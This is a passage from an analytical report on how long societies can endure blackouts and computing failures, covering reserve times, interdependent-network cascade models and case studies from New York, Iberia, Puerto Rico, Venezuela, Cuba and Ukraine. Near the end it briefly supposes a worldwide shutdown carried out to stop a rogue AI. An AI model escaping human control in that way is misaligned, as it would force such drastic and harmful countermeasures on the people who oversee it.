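| Local telephone exchanges | Batteries | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Mobile phone masts | Batteries | 15 minutes to 8 hours |
| Federal government networks | Generator fuel | 2 to 3 days |
| Water supply | Water in tanks and towers | Usually less than a day at normal use |
| Waterworks with generators | Fuel | About 5 days |
| Livestock farms | Generator fuel | About a day |
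| Food warehouses | Generator fuel | 34 hours on average |
| Food shops | Goods on shelves | 2 to 5 days |
| Hospitals | Generator fuel | 1 to 2 days |
| Hospital pharmacies | Medicines | 2 weeks at average demand |

Some of this has changed. Deutsche Telekom has moved its customers from analogue and ISDN lines to internet telephony, so landlines that work through a power cut have largely disappeared. Germany's civil protection office now advises operators of important sites to keep enough generator fuel for 72 hours, though they may not all do so. Many more homes now have solar panels and batteries, but a standard installation shuts down with the grid unless it has additional backup equipment.

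Members of the International Energy Agency, including Germany, have agreed to hold oil reserves equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which looks much larger than anything in the table. But a hospital whose diesel runs out on the second day still needs a tanker to arrive before then.

Several of the fallbacks also depend on help from places that still have power. Banks move essential work and staff to other regions, lorries bring in food and medicine, and soldiers arrive with field kitchens and vehicles. The study's scenario leaves a large area unaffected, so its results are probably too optimistic for a worldwide blackout.

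In other respects the study may be too gloomy. It says it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole", but does not define collapse precisely. Its evidence supports the conclusion that the state could no longer guarantee vital supplies after a few days. The country would still have its wells, farms, fuel depots and full warehouses, and people who could reorganise them. The second premise of the survival argument, that reserves run out within days or weeks, therefore holds well for telephones and hospitals, but for water and food it depends on how quickly people can ration and deliver what they already have.

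### How one failure causes another

Many failures in a long blackout come directly from the loss of electricity, which stops trains, pumps and cash machines on the first day. Others are cascades, in which one failure causes another, as when a waterworks runs out of diesel and the hospital it supplies loses its water.

Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly set out the usual vocabulary in *Identifying, Understanding, and Analyzing Critical Infrastructure Interdependencies* (2001). They distinguish four kinds of link between systems:

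- **Physical:** one system needs something that another produces. A waterworks needs electricity, and a gas-fired power station needs gas.
- **Cyber:** one system needs information that another carries, as grid controllers need readings from distant substations.
- **Geographic:** two systems share a location, so one event can damage both. A flood might destroy a power cable and a telephone cable under the same bridge.
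- **Logical:** the link runs through something else, often human decisions, rules or markets. The supplier who will not deliver to a shop with no working card terminal is an example.

Rinaldi and colleagues also distinguish cascades from two other kinds of failure. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail for the same reason, as when a blackout stops trains and cash machines together. In an escalating failure, one breakdown makes a separate one worse or slower to repair. In the German study, the loss of telephone service worsens nearly every other problem because it delays fuel deliveries, ambulances and repair crews.

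Some of these links run in both directions. Petermann and colleagues report that the Swiss civil protection office rated how strongly the failure of each of 31 services would affect the others, from 0 (no effect) to 3 (a very large effect). A loss of electricity scored 3 for its effect on telecommunications, and a loss of telecommunications scored 2 for its effect on electricity. Across all the services, electricity's scores added up to 68 and telecommunications' to 45, out of a possible 93. The scores are expert judgements, not measurements, but they fit the earlier finding that computer trouble can weaken a grid without shutting it down.

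### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) shows mathematically how failures can spread between two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a network of power stations and a network of the computers that control them. A version published in *Nature* in 2010 prompted much further research.

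In the model, each network consists of linked points called nodes. Each power station is paired with one computer, and if either fails, so does the other. A node also stops working if damage cuts it off from the main connected part of its own network.

The cascade begins when an accident disables a random share of the power stations, along with their partner computers. The damage splits the power network into pieces, and the stations outside the largest piece stop. Their computers stop too. That splits the computer network, which disables more computers and therefore more stations. The process repeats until only a stable core or almost nothing is left.

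For networks with randomly placed links, the result comes down to a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the first accident, k the average number of links per node, and x the share still working at the end. The chance that none of a node's links leads to the working core is e^(−kx), where e is about 2.718. In a single network, a node works if it survived the accident and has at least one link to the core:

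x = p(1 − e^(−kx))

In a coupled pair, the node's partner must have such a link in its own network as well, so the term in brackets appears twice:

x = p(1 − e^(−kx))²

The square makes a great difference. The first equation has a solution above zero whenever p is greater than 1/k. With four links per node, p can fall to 25 percent, so the network fragments only after 75 percent of its nodes have gone. The second equation has such a solution only when p is at least 2.4554/k. With four links this is 61 percent, and the pair fragments after a loss of about 39 percent. (The abstract gives the constant as 2.445, which is a misprint, and one term in the printed equation for the threshold has the wrong sign. The corrected equation gives 2.4554.)

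The coupled pair also fails more suddenly than a single network, whose working part shrinks smoothly towards zero as damage increases. At the pair's threshold, 31 percent of the nodes still work, but slightly more damage leaves almost none. A single network with the same initial damage would still have about 54 percent of its nodes working. An operator might therefore have little warning that a badly damaged but functioning pair was about to fail completely.

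The threshold depends heavily on the number of links, as the same formulas show:

| Average links per node | Loss that fragments a single network | Loss that fragments a coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 2% |
| 3 | 67% | 18% |
| 4 | 75% | 39% |
| 6 | 83% | 59% |

In the paper's model, a small failure can bring down everything only if the networks are sparse, though people often cite the paper as if this were true in general. With four links per node, an accident has to destroy more than a third of the system before the cascade destroys the rest. Real transmission grids are fairly sparse. A widely used map of the grid in the western United States averages about 2.7 links per node, which would put the threshold below 10 percent if that grid were a random network with a fully dependent twin. The real grid is not random and has no such twin, so the figure shows only how sensitive the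 model is to the number of links.

Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the nodes with very many links, lose their usual advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs hold a single network together after random damage, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a node in the other network that has only one or two links, and the hub fails when that node becomes isolated. For the same average number of links, a pair with a few large hubs and many poorly connected nodes is therefore more fragile than a pair in which every node has about the same number.

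### Partial dependence and repair

The model leaves out the fact that real systems depend on each other only in part. Staff may be able to run a power station by hand, a telephone exchange has batteries, and a hospital has diesel. In the model, every node effectively has a reserve time of zero, and nobody repairs anything during the cascade. The links are also random, regardless of geography, whereas engineers usually connect a substation to its neighbours.

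Later models relax these assumptions one at a time. In *Interdependent Networks* (2010), Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin allowed some nodes to work without a partner. When the share of dependent nodes falls below a critical level, the system declines gradually, as a single network does, instead of collapsing suddenly. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), which shares its title with the original paper, covers both full and partial dependence. In its example of tightly linked networks, one power station fails, the failure spreads through servers to other stations, and more than half of the system loses power.

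Backup supplies at selected sites can have a similar effect. In *Eradicating catastrophic collapse in interdependent networks via reinforced nodes* (2017), Yuan, Hu and colleagues gave some nodes an independent supply, so that they and the nodes connected to them could keep working when cut off from the main network. In pairs of random networks, reinforcing at most about 18 percent of the nodes was enough to prevent a sudden collapse. This supports some of the German study's recommendations. Petermann and colleagues proposed local power networks that could run separately from the national grid and supply hospitals, control centres and food warehouses. They also suggested equipping one food shop for every 10,000 people to stay open in a disaster.

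Repair can also stop a cascade if it is fast enough. *Recovery of Interdependent Networks* (Di Muro, La Rocca and colleagues, 2016) models crews restoring failed nodes next to the part that still works. After moderate damage, the networks recover fully if the repair rate is above a critical value, and collapse otherwise. After severe initial damage, no amount of this kind of repair saves them. In a real blackout, the repair rate would depend on fuel and telephones, so it could fall just when crews had the most to do.

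Other researchers have replaced the abstract networks with data on real grids. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, cites work by Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), who simulated cascades in the North American grid under many different operating conditions. They found that the equipment vulnerable to cascades made up a small but central part of the network, and that large cascades were much more likely to start near it. Most failures would therefore do little harm, but a few near this equipment could do a great deal. Operators can use this finding to decide what to protect first, and an attacker could use it to choose targets.

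The later work makes total collapse look less likely than the original model did, provided that sites have backup power and crews can keep working. Most of these models measure a cascade in rounds of failure instead of hours, so the later work does not show how long one would take. A round could take seconds when a power line overloads and disconnects, or two days when a hospital's diesel runs out.

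## What real blackouts have done

Real blackouts provide the timings missing from the network models and show how people cope when reserves run low. The seven cases here range from one day to several years of repeated failures.

| Place | When | Cause | People affected | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central Auckland | February to March 1998 | Four power cables failed | About 74,000 workers and 6,000 residents | Five weeks |
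| New York City | August 2003 | Line failures that began in Ohio | 8 million, out of about 55 million across the region | 29 hours |
| Puerto Rico | From September 2017 | Hurricane Maria | 3.3 million | Months; almost a year for the last customers |
| Venezuela | March 2019 | Disputed: neglect or sabotage | Most of about 28 million | About a week |
| Spain and Portugal | 28 April 2025 | Runaway voltage | Over 50 million | About 10 hours, up to 17 in places |
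| Ukraine | From October 2022 | Russian attacks | Tens of millions | Repeated cuts of hours or days |
| Cuba | From October 2024 | Old plants, too little fuel | About 10 million | Repeated collapses, with daily cuts in between |

The number of deaths a blackout causes is harder to measure than its length. Officials usually record only deaths with an obvious link to the outage, such as those in a fire started by a candle. Researchers instead estimate excess deaths, meaning the number of people who died minus the number who would probably have died in the same period with the power on. They estimate the second number from deaths in earlier years, so the result always has a margin of error.

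### How a one-day blackout kills

The 2003 New York blackout began shortly after four on a hot Thursday afternoon. All the city's 11,600 traffic signals went dark, according to Baruch College's *Blackout of 2003*. Lifts and underground trains stopped with people inside, many high-rise flats had no running water, and most pharmacies and food shops closed. The whole city had power again by the following evening.

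The city's health department attributed six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide poisoning. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared the city's death records with a statistical model of its usual mortality, allowing for weather and season, and found about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the extra deaths came from disease. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* gives the breakdown: 12 accidents, 38 deaths from heart and circulatory conditions, three from respiratory problems and 37 from other illnesses. The risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, whereas it would have dipped below normal if the blackout had killed only people who would have died a few days later anyway.

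Death records do not show how the blackout killed people with heart disease. Heat, stairs, fear, slow ambulances and missed medicines could all have contributed. The cause is clearer for people who relied on breathing equipment. *Effects of the August 2003 blackout* (2005) reports that emergency calls across the city rose by 58 percent, and that 65 people came to one large hospital because a ventilator, oxygen compressor or similar device had stopped working at home. The hospital admitted 37 of them. It had no such cases in the weeks before and after. These patients had a reserve time of hours at most, while the city's warehouses still held plenty of food. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 7.6 percent of the city's households include someone who uses electric medical equipment.

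### Spain and Portugal, 2025

The blackout of 28 April 2025 took less than half a minute to develop. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, sets out the sequence. Voltage in Spain had been fluctuating since about 10:30, and steps operators took to calm the grid also pushed the voltage up. At 12:32:57, generators supplying 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada. Another 1,655 megawatts followed elsewhere in Spain within 20 seconds.

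Many of those generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing them raised it further, and the higher voltage made protective equipment disconnect more generators. By 12:33:21 the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too. The Spanish and Portuguese grids have an automatic defence that cuts off some customers to save the rest, but it is designed for power shortages and could not stop a surge in voltage.

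The investigators found several causes. Many wind and solar plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage, some conventional plants did less to control it than the rules required, and operators had to switch on stabilising equipment by hand. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that renewable plants could have helped control the voltage if Spain had required them to.

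Phones, trains, airports and shops stopped, but hospitals kept going, according to press reports collected in Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. The grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025) restored 99.95 percent of Spanish demand by seven the next morning. In ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*, the head of the expert panel, Klaus Kaschnitz, called the recovery "quite rapid" but wanted telephone networks that can last 24 hours and more tests of black-start equipment.

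Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Fires, or fumes from makeshift heating, lighting or generators, caused four of the eight. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimate 167 excess deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the next two, with a range of 28 to 300. More than half were women aged 85 or over. The study found no clear increase in Portugal.

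This evidence is weaker than the evidence from New York. Over the full week, Spain's excess deaths largely disappear, perhaps because the blackout brought some frail people's deaths forward by only a few days. Spain's national monitoring system produced a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths, but with a range that includes zero. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, checked 162 spring days from six years and found 11 with a larger three-day excess, so an increase of this size is not rare in ordinary times. Mild weather may explain why the effect was smaller than in New York.

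### Auckland and Venezuela

In Auckland, the four main cables into the city centre failed one after another during a hot summer, the last on 20 February 1998. A ministerial inquiry criticised the power company's risk management and contingency planning. The company's board had known for five years that the cables might fail, but its only response was to build a tunnel for replacement cables, and the tunnel was not ready in time.

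The centre then had little power for five weeks, until workers finished a temporary overhead line. Without lifts and air conditioning, the office towers were nearly useless. Most of the people who worked there moved to suburban offices or worked from home, and most residents found somewhere else to live. Companies brought in generators, and a ship in the harbour fed power into the local network. Accounts of the crisis describe large business losses but not large numbers of deaths. This is weak evidence about whether people could survive without power, because anyone in the blackout area could walk to a suburb with lights, water and open shops.

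On 7 March 2019 nearly all of Venezuela lost power, and much of the country had no reliable supply until 14 March. The government blamed sabotage, but outside experts and sources in the state power company blamed poor maintenance and the loss of skilled staff, many of whom had emigrated.

The Caracas metro stopped at once, and phone service soon failed in many areas. The water supply then failed too, because pumps have to lift most of it from much lower ground. Many households had installed tanks after frequent water cuts in earlier years. Others filled containers at springs on the mountain above the city, and some collected water from a pipe that drained into the polluted Guaire river.

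Paying for goods was unusually difficult. Hyperinflation had made banknotes scarce, so most people paid by card. When the terminals stopped working, card users could not buy food even from shops that had it. Traders took US dollars instead when they could.

Hospitals suffered most. Many had generators that were broken or short of fuel, and they already lacked medicines. Doctors for Health, a network of hospital doctors, counted about two dozen patients who died because of the outage. Codevida, a patients' group, reported 15 deaths among people who had missed dialysis. The government denied the reports. Neither group could count people who died at home, so the true toll was probably higher. Nobody has measured it as carefully as New York's.

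### Puerto Rico's disputed death toll

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, two weeks after another hurricane had damaged the grid, and the whole island lost power. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018. From the hurricane to the end of December, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. In the most remote areas, 83 percent of households had no power for the entire period.

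These times are far longer than the reserves of any service in the German study would last. Islanders drank bottled water, queued at tankers and filled containers from mountain streams. Neighbours shared generators, and volunteers opened community kitchens. Some of these fallbacks were dangerous. Doctors reported dozens of suspected cases of leptospirosis, which people can catch from water contaminated by animal urine.

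In early December the official death toll was 64. The figure was so low because the island's forensic institute had to confirm every hurricane death, either by receiving the body in San Juan or by sending an examiner. Doctors also had little training in recording deaths that a disaster had caused indirectly. A diabetic who died because insulin had spoiled in a warm refrigerator could easily be recorded as an ordinary diabetes death.

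Kishore and colleagues asked each household who had died during 2017. Respondents reported 38 deaths after the hurricane among 9,522 people, an annual rate of 14.3 per 1,000. That was 62 percent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaling the difference up to the whole island gave an estimate of 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December.

News reports repeated that number widely, though the survey could not support such precision. At the 2016 death rate, the sample would have had between 23 and 24 deaths. The estimate came from about 15 deaths beyond that, each of which represented roughly 300 on the island. Three more or three fewer deaths in the sample would have changed the estimate by nearly a thousand. The statistical range was 793 to 8,498, and the researchers at the Harvard FXB Center (2018) wrote in their FAQ, "We do not know exactly how many people died".

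The official study, George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, used death registrations instead of a sample. The researchers used records going back to 2010 to model how many people would have died without the hurricane, then subtracted that number from the deaths registered between September 2017 and February 2018. They estimated 2,975 excess deaths, with a much narrower range of 2,658 to 3,290. Puerto Rico's government adopted 2,975 as its death toll.

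Even with complete records, the estimate of excess deaths depends on who was still on the island. About 8 percent of the population left over those months, which would normally have reduced the number of deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* simply compares death registrations over a slightly longer period with those of a year earlier, and finds 1,650 more. The official study allowed for the people who had left, which lowers the expected number of deaths and raises the excess.

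The survey and the official study do not contradict each other, since 2,975 lies well inside the survey's range. Carlos Santos-Burgoa, who led the official study, told *GW Today* that the survey's figure was higher because it had not handled household size accurately. That explanation is not convincing by itself, because the survey also could not count people who had lived alone and died, as nobody was left to answer the door. When Kishore and colleagues adjusted for this and for household size, their estimate rose to 5,740.

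Other features of the survey could have made its estimate too high. The sample was older than the island's population. Families also reported only 18 deaths for the nearly nine months before the hurricane, less than a third of the normal rate, so they may have forgotten earlier deaths or misremembered some as happening after the storm. The official figure is better because it rests on thousands of recorded deaths.

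Both numbers reflect more than the blackout, because the hurricane also blocked roads, flooded homes and closed clinics. Families blamed about a third of the deaths in the survey on delayed or interrupted medical care, and just under a tenth directly on the hurricane. Remote areas waited longer for power, but the survey found no clear sign that more people died there. The sample included so few deaths that the survey could easily have missed a difference.

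A study of Florida nursing homes separates the two causes better, because Hurricane Irma cut the power to some homes in 2017 and not others. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* reports that residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die within a week, and about 10 percent more likely within 30 days.

### Cuba and Ukraine

Cuba's grid collapsed in October 2024 after its largest power station failed, and it has collapsed many times since. The power plants are old, and the country cannot afford enough fuel or spare parts. Since January 2026, a US energy blockade has also stopped it from importing fuel and parts for the plants, according to the Associated Press's *Cuba hit with another blackout* (2026).

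Cuba's national grid collapsed eight times in 2026 by the middle of October, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Energy Crisis Explained* (2026). A September report, CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026), gave the number as "at least" six, and reporters may differ over which failures count as national. Restarting the grid is slow. Most of the island was still dark almost 24 hours after the collapse of 6 July, according to Vasquez's *Cuba Faces Prolonged Blackout Nearly 24 Hours After National Grid Collapse* (2026). Even a working grid leaves many people without power. On 25 October, when the country was already short of more than 1,700 megawatts, a line fault cut off two eastern provinces, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026).

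Cubans cook on charcoal or firewood when the power is off, store water when it is running, and use whatever batteries and solar panels they can get. People in Havana complain of shortages of food, water and electricity, and there have been protests. There seems to be no reliable estimate of excess deaths. Any estimate would have to separate the effects of the blackouts from those of emigration and an economic crisis that has also emptied pharmacies.

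Russia began systematically attacking Ukraine's power stations and substations with missiles and drones in October 2022. An attack on 23 November left most of the country without power and forced its nuclear plants off the grid. Crews restored power in stages over the next few days. Later attacks destroyed much of the country's generating capacity, so power cuts continued even between strikes.

The winter of 2025–26, the most recent full one, was among the hardest. In January 2026, during severe frost, an attack cut off the heating in about 6,000 blocks of flats in Kyiv, roughly half the city's total. Central plants heat most flats there with hot water, which electric pumps circulate. If the water stops moving in a hard frost, workers have to drain the pipes to keep them from bursting. The mayor urged residents to leave temporarily if they had somewhere else to stay.

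Ukraine has coped mainly by rationing electricity. The grid operator publishes a timetable of cuts, and households cook, wash and charge batteries when they have power. Shops run generators on the pavement. The government has opened thousands of heated shelters, called Points of Invincibility, where people can charge a phone, get a hot drink and go online. Nobody can reliably separate deaths caused by the outages from those caused by the war's other effects, so Ukraine's experience is more useful for studying how people adapt to blackouts than for estimating how many die from them.

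Neither country has gone weeks without any electricity. A few hours of power a day can refill a water tower, recharge a phone mast's batteries and keep a freezer cold, so the same small reserves can be used repeatedly.

### Who died and how others coped

Three of the blackouts have excess-death estimates good enough to compare with the first official counts.

| Blackout | Deaths first linked to it | Estimated excess deaths | Excess deaths per million residents |
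|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 6 | About 90 | 11 |
| Mainland Spain, 2025 | 7 | 167 | 4 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 64 | 2,975 | 890 |

Early counts missed more than nine in ten deaths, so a low official toll soon after a blackout is poor evidence that few people died. Even so, Puerto Rico lost fewer than one in a thousand residents, including those killed by the storm itself. Excess deaths there averaged about 5 per million people a day over the six months, no higher than in New York. If the second premise were true of food and water in Puerto Rico, daily deaths should have risen steeply once stocks ran out.

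The dead were mostly people who were already ill or old. In Puerto Rico, the risk of death stayed high longest for men over 65 and people in the poorest municipalities. Of the households surveyed there, 9.5 percent had trouble with breathing equipment that needed electricity, and more than 14 percent could not get medicines. Venezuela's known victims were hospital and dialysis patients. No study of these blackouts found large numbers of healthy adults dying of thirst or hunger.

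Public order held in most places. New Yorkers directed traffic alongside the police in 2003, and people in Madrid did the same in 2025 or gathered around battery radios. But a blackout of about a day in New York in July 1977 brought widespread looting and arson, and the police made more than 3,000 arrests. In Maracaibo, Venezuela's second city, looters stripped several hundred businesses in March 2019. Both cities were already in deep economic trouble, and Maracaibo had endured years of power cuts. How people behave seems to depend at least as much on conditions before the blackout as on its length.

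### Help from outside

All these places could get help from places that still had power. Auckland's suburbs kept their electricity. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids with electricity from France and Morocco as well as their own hydroelectric plants, according to ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025). Puerto Rico, which imports most of its food, received meals, fuel, generators and thousands of repair workers from the mainland United States, and 41 percent of the people who left their homes because of the hurricane went there. Ukraine imports electricity from the European Union, and other countries have donated transformers and generators. A worldwide loss of power would remove nearly all of this help, so we can't assume the death rate would be as low.

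Venezuela and Cuba weaken the objection a little. Venezuela restarted its grid largely with its own dams and crews, while its government was on bad terms with many who might have helped. Cuba has lost most of its fuel imports and still functions, though badly. But Venezuela's blackout lasted only about a week, and ships can still bring food and medicine to Cuba. Several of the cases were also worse than a loss of power alone would have been, because Puerto Rico had been hit by a hurricane, Ukraine was at war, and Venezuela's hospitals were already failing.

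The objection weakens the finding about who dies first the least, because a person on a home ventilator can die within hours, long before help could arrive from abroad. A worldwide blackout would put such people at risk everywhere at once. The New York figures can therefore serve as a rough guide to the first day of a larger blackout in hot weather.

People could still draw water from springs, burn wood, share food, walk, and direct traffic by hand. They could not count on bottled water, new generators, spare transformers or somewhere better to go, and people relied heavily on these in the longer blackouts. They would probably cooperate in the first few days, because people in these blackouts usually helped one another before any aid reached them. Cooperation is less certain after several weeks, since everyone in these blackouts had good reason to expect the power to come back.

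## What happens when computing fails but the power stays on

When only the computing fails, pumps still have electricity, refrigerators can stay cold and trains can still draw current. But staff may be unable to find a patient's records, take a card payment or monitor a distant valve. The harm depends on whether they can do the work manually. Several outages have disabled large parts of a country's computing for hours or days, and some governments have cut off the internet for weeks, but no outage has yet disabled all of a country's computing.

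### CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update made the software look for 21 pieces of information when it had only 20. Because the software ran in the core of Windows, trying to read the missing piece crashed the whole computer. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed could not download the correction. In most cases someone had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Ten days later CrowdStrike said about 99 percent of its Windows customers' machines were back online.

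Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights worldwide on the first day. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up. Some hospitals postponed operations, and many English family doctors lost access to records. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who had been scanning American hospitals' online services, found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Staff or patients used about a fifth of the affected services directly in care. CrowdStrike disputed the findings, and the scans could not show whether any patients were harmed.

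The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 began when a rare clash between two automated programs erased the internet address they were updating for a large database in Northern Virginia. The database was working, but other computers could not find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours. By then other Amazon services had built up backlogs, and full recovery took about 15 hours.

The Amazon outage affected services including Snapchat, several British banks and the UK tax authority's website. Airlines reported only minor delays, and hospitals largely carried on. Amazon's engineers could repair the fault centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to visit their machines one at a time. Repair time therefore depends heavily on whether the broken machines can still receive instructions.

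### The American outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures for nearly five hours. The agency blamed a flood of data that destabilised old equipment on the air traffic network (Halldale Group, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, a modest load by modern standards. These attempts disrupted radar and radio at 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic.

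Investigators traced the excess traffic to a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris was installing a new router. The network stabilised when L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA blames the old network and says its modernisation programme was not at fault, but a new router may have triggered more traffic than the old equipment could handle. The FAA has since stopped installing new routers, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026).

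The fallback for air travel is to land and wait. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all landed safely. Some radar and radio channels still worked, so controllers could track aircraft and talk to pilots. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port points out in Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026) that people rather than the router stopped the flights, because they could no longer trust their information. Airlines and other operators cancelled 12,462 flights that day, though the FAA says the stop did not directly cause every cancellation.

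Microsoft's outage had begun a day earlier. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to a hidden Windows defect in the servers that direct traffic to its email service. Three ordinary conditions exposed the defect: some servers were out of use, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the remaining ones, and North American usage was at its peak.

Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) quotes a preliminary report on how the failure spread. Nearly 14 percent of the servers' capacity was already missing. If traffic was spread evenly, each remaining server had about 16 percent more than its normal load. As servers froze, Microsoft's software sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. Within two hours more than 80 percent had stopped responding, so an even spread would have given the rest at least five times their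 normal load.

The hospital outages lasted much longer. Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire began sending ambulances elsewhere on 9 November and was still doing so in early December (EMS1, *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another*, 2026). A nearby hospital, itself under strain, asked crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere when it was safe. In California, Ridgecrest Regional Hospital took its computers offline after a cyber incident and had delays filling prescriptions (Topping, *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident*, 2026).

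Other hospitals had similar trouble in October. A cyberattack led New Mexico's only top-level trauma centre to divert ambulances and its parent organisation to cancel clinics, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026). DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes how staff at a small hospital switched to paper, which let them keep the emergency room open and treat some patients, but sent critical patients elsewhere. Nearby hospitals with working computers could take the diverted patients, but diverting ambulances would not help if every hospital lost its computers at once.

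### What part AI played

*Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages* (Barmann, 2026) also lists outages at United Airlines, the bank JPMorganChase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA). Barmann suggests a common cause: AI was finding so many security flaws that companies were rushing out repairs, and some repairs broke things. *Trust, but prepare* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report that bank executives and NSA officials told lawmakers rushed repairs had contributed to some of that week's outages.

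This explanation is plausible for the banks, but it does not fit the air traffic failure, which the FAA traces to a network fault. It also fits Microsoft's outage poorly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI was finding flaws at "breakneck" speed and forcing the company to release repairs without its usual care. But the defect that caused the email failure came from a change in July, which Microsoft introduced over several weeks and then ran for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they ran on older, less powerful machines, which were less prone to it.

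It is also disputed whether hackers were responsible. The FAA found no sign of an attack, and Microsoft told reporters the same, according to *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* (Spiker, 2026). Barmann cites a New York Times report that nobody could yet say whether the Arkansas router was faulty, badly installed or sabotaged. The hospitals did report actual or suspected cyber incidents, but that does not mean attackers used AI. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes the columnist John Herrman's view that the cluster of outages was probably a "lumpy coincidence", though Herrman expects such outages to become routine.

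The outages also made people stock up. Mathis refers to a panic-buying spree, and Barmann to a surge of interest in two-way radios and camp stoves, but neither gives sales figures. Panic buying doesn't destroy food, but it empties shops sooner, which lengthens the reserve time of households that can afford to buy early and shortens it for the rest.

### Weeks without the internet

Governments have cut internet access for long enough to test whether a society can survive weeks of disruption. In January 2026, during nationwide protests, Iran's government cut off nearly all access to the outside internet for about three weeks. It cut access again when war began on 28 February, and that shutdown lasted longer.

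Iranians lost foreign websites and messaging apps, and for some of the January shutdown they also had trouble making phone calls and sending texts. Businesses that sold through Instagram lost most of their customers. Families abroad could not reach relatives, and it became much harder to document the killing of protesters. But losing foreign websites did not shut down power stations, waterworks or bakeries, and the government kept banking and many local services running, with interruptions, on a domestic network that Iran had spent years building.

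Iran's communications minister estimated that the January internet shutdown cost about 50 trillion rials (roughly $35 million) a day in lost business, but nobody has measured the full effect. The losses from Egypt's five-day internet shutdown in 2011 are better documented. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimated direct losses of at least $90 million, or $18 million a day, about 3 percent of Egypt's daily output. That estimate excludes losses in tourism and online trade.

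Longer shutdowns have done more damage. The Indian government cut off communications in Kashmir in August 2019, and residents had no mobile internet for more than five months. The local chamber of commerce estimated losses of about $2.4 billion in the first four months, but that figure also includes the effects of curfews and strikes. Patients and doctors struggled to contact each other while the phones were down. Even so, several million people lived through the shutdown without a general failure of food or water supplies.

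A volcanic eruption on 15 January 2022 broke the only cable linking Tonga to the outside internet, and repairs took about five weeks. Satellite links restored a little capacity in the meantime. People had difficulty receiving money from relatives abroad, which many Tongan families rely on, while ships and aircraft brought supplies.

All these places kept local computers, and usually some kind of local network. They also traded with countries whose ports, banks and factories still had the internet. The shutdowns are therefore good evidence that a country can survive for weeks without the outside internet, but weaker evidence about a worldwide loss, including a deliberate one to stop a rogue AI.

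### Clocks in orbit

Phone masts, grid sensors and financial firms can all lose their common source of time if GPS or its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts fail. London Economics' *Resilient Time Dissemination* reports that data centres and emergency services also need precise time. This dependence is hidden because two networks with different owners, cables and power supplies can still rely on the same time source.

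ITU warns that a long loss of the signals "could be catastrophic" without another way to keep time. Local clocks provide that reserve. If a clock drifts at a steady rate, then:

reserve time = largest error allowed ÷ rate of drift

Many newer mobile networks must keep their masts' clocks within about 1.5 microseconds of a common time, or neighbouring masts start to interfere with each other. The drift rates below are round numbers for illustration.

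| Local clock | Drift | Time until it is 1.5 microseconds out |
|---|---|---|
| Good quartz clock | 1 part in 10 billion | About 4 hours |
| Rubidium atomic clock | 1 part in 100 billion | About 42 hours |
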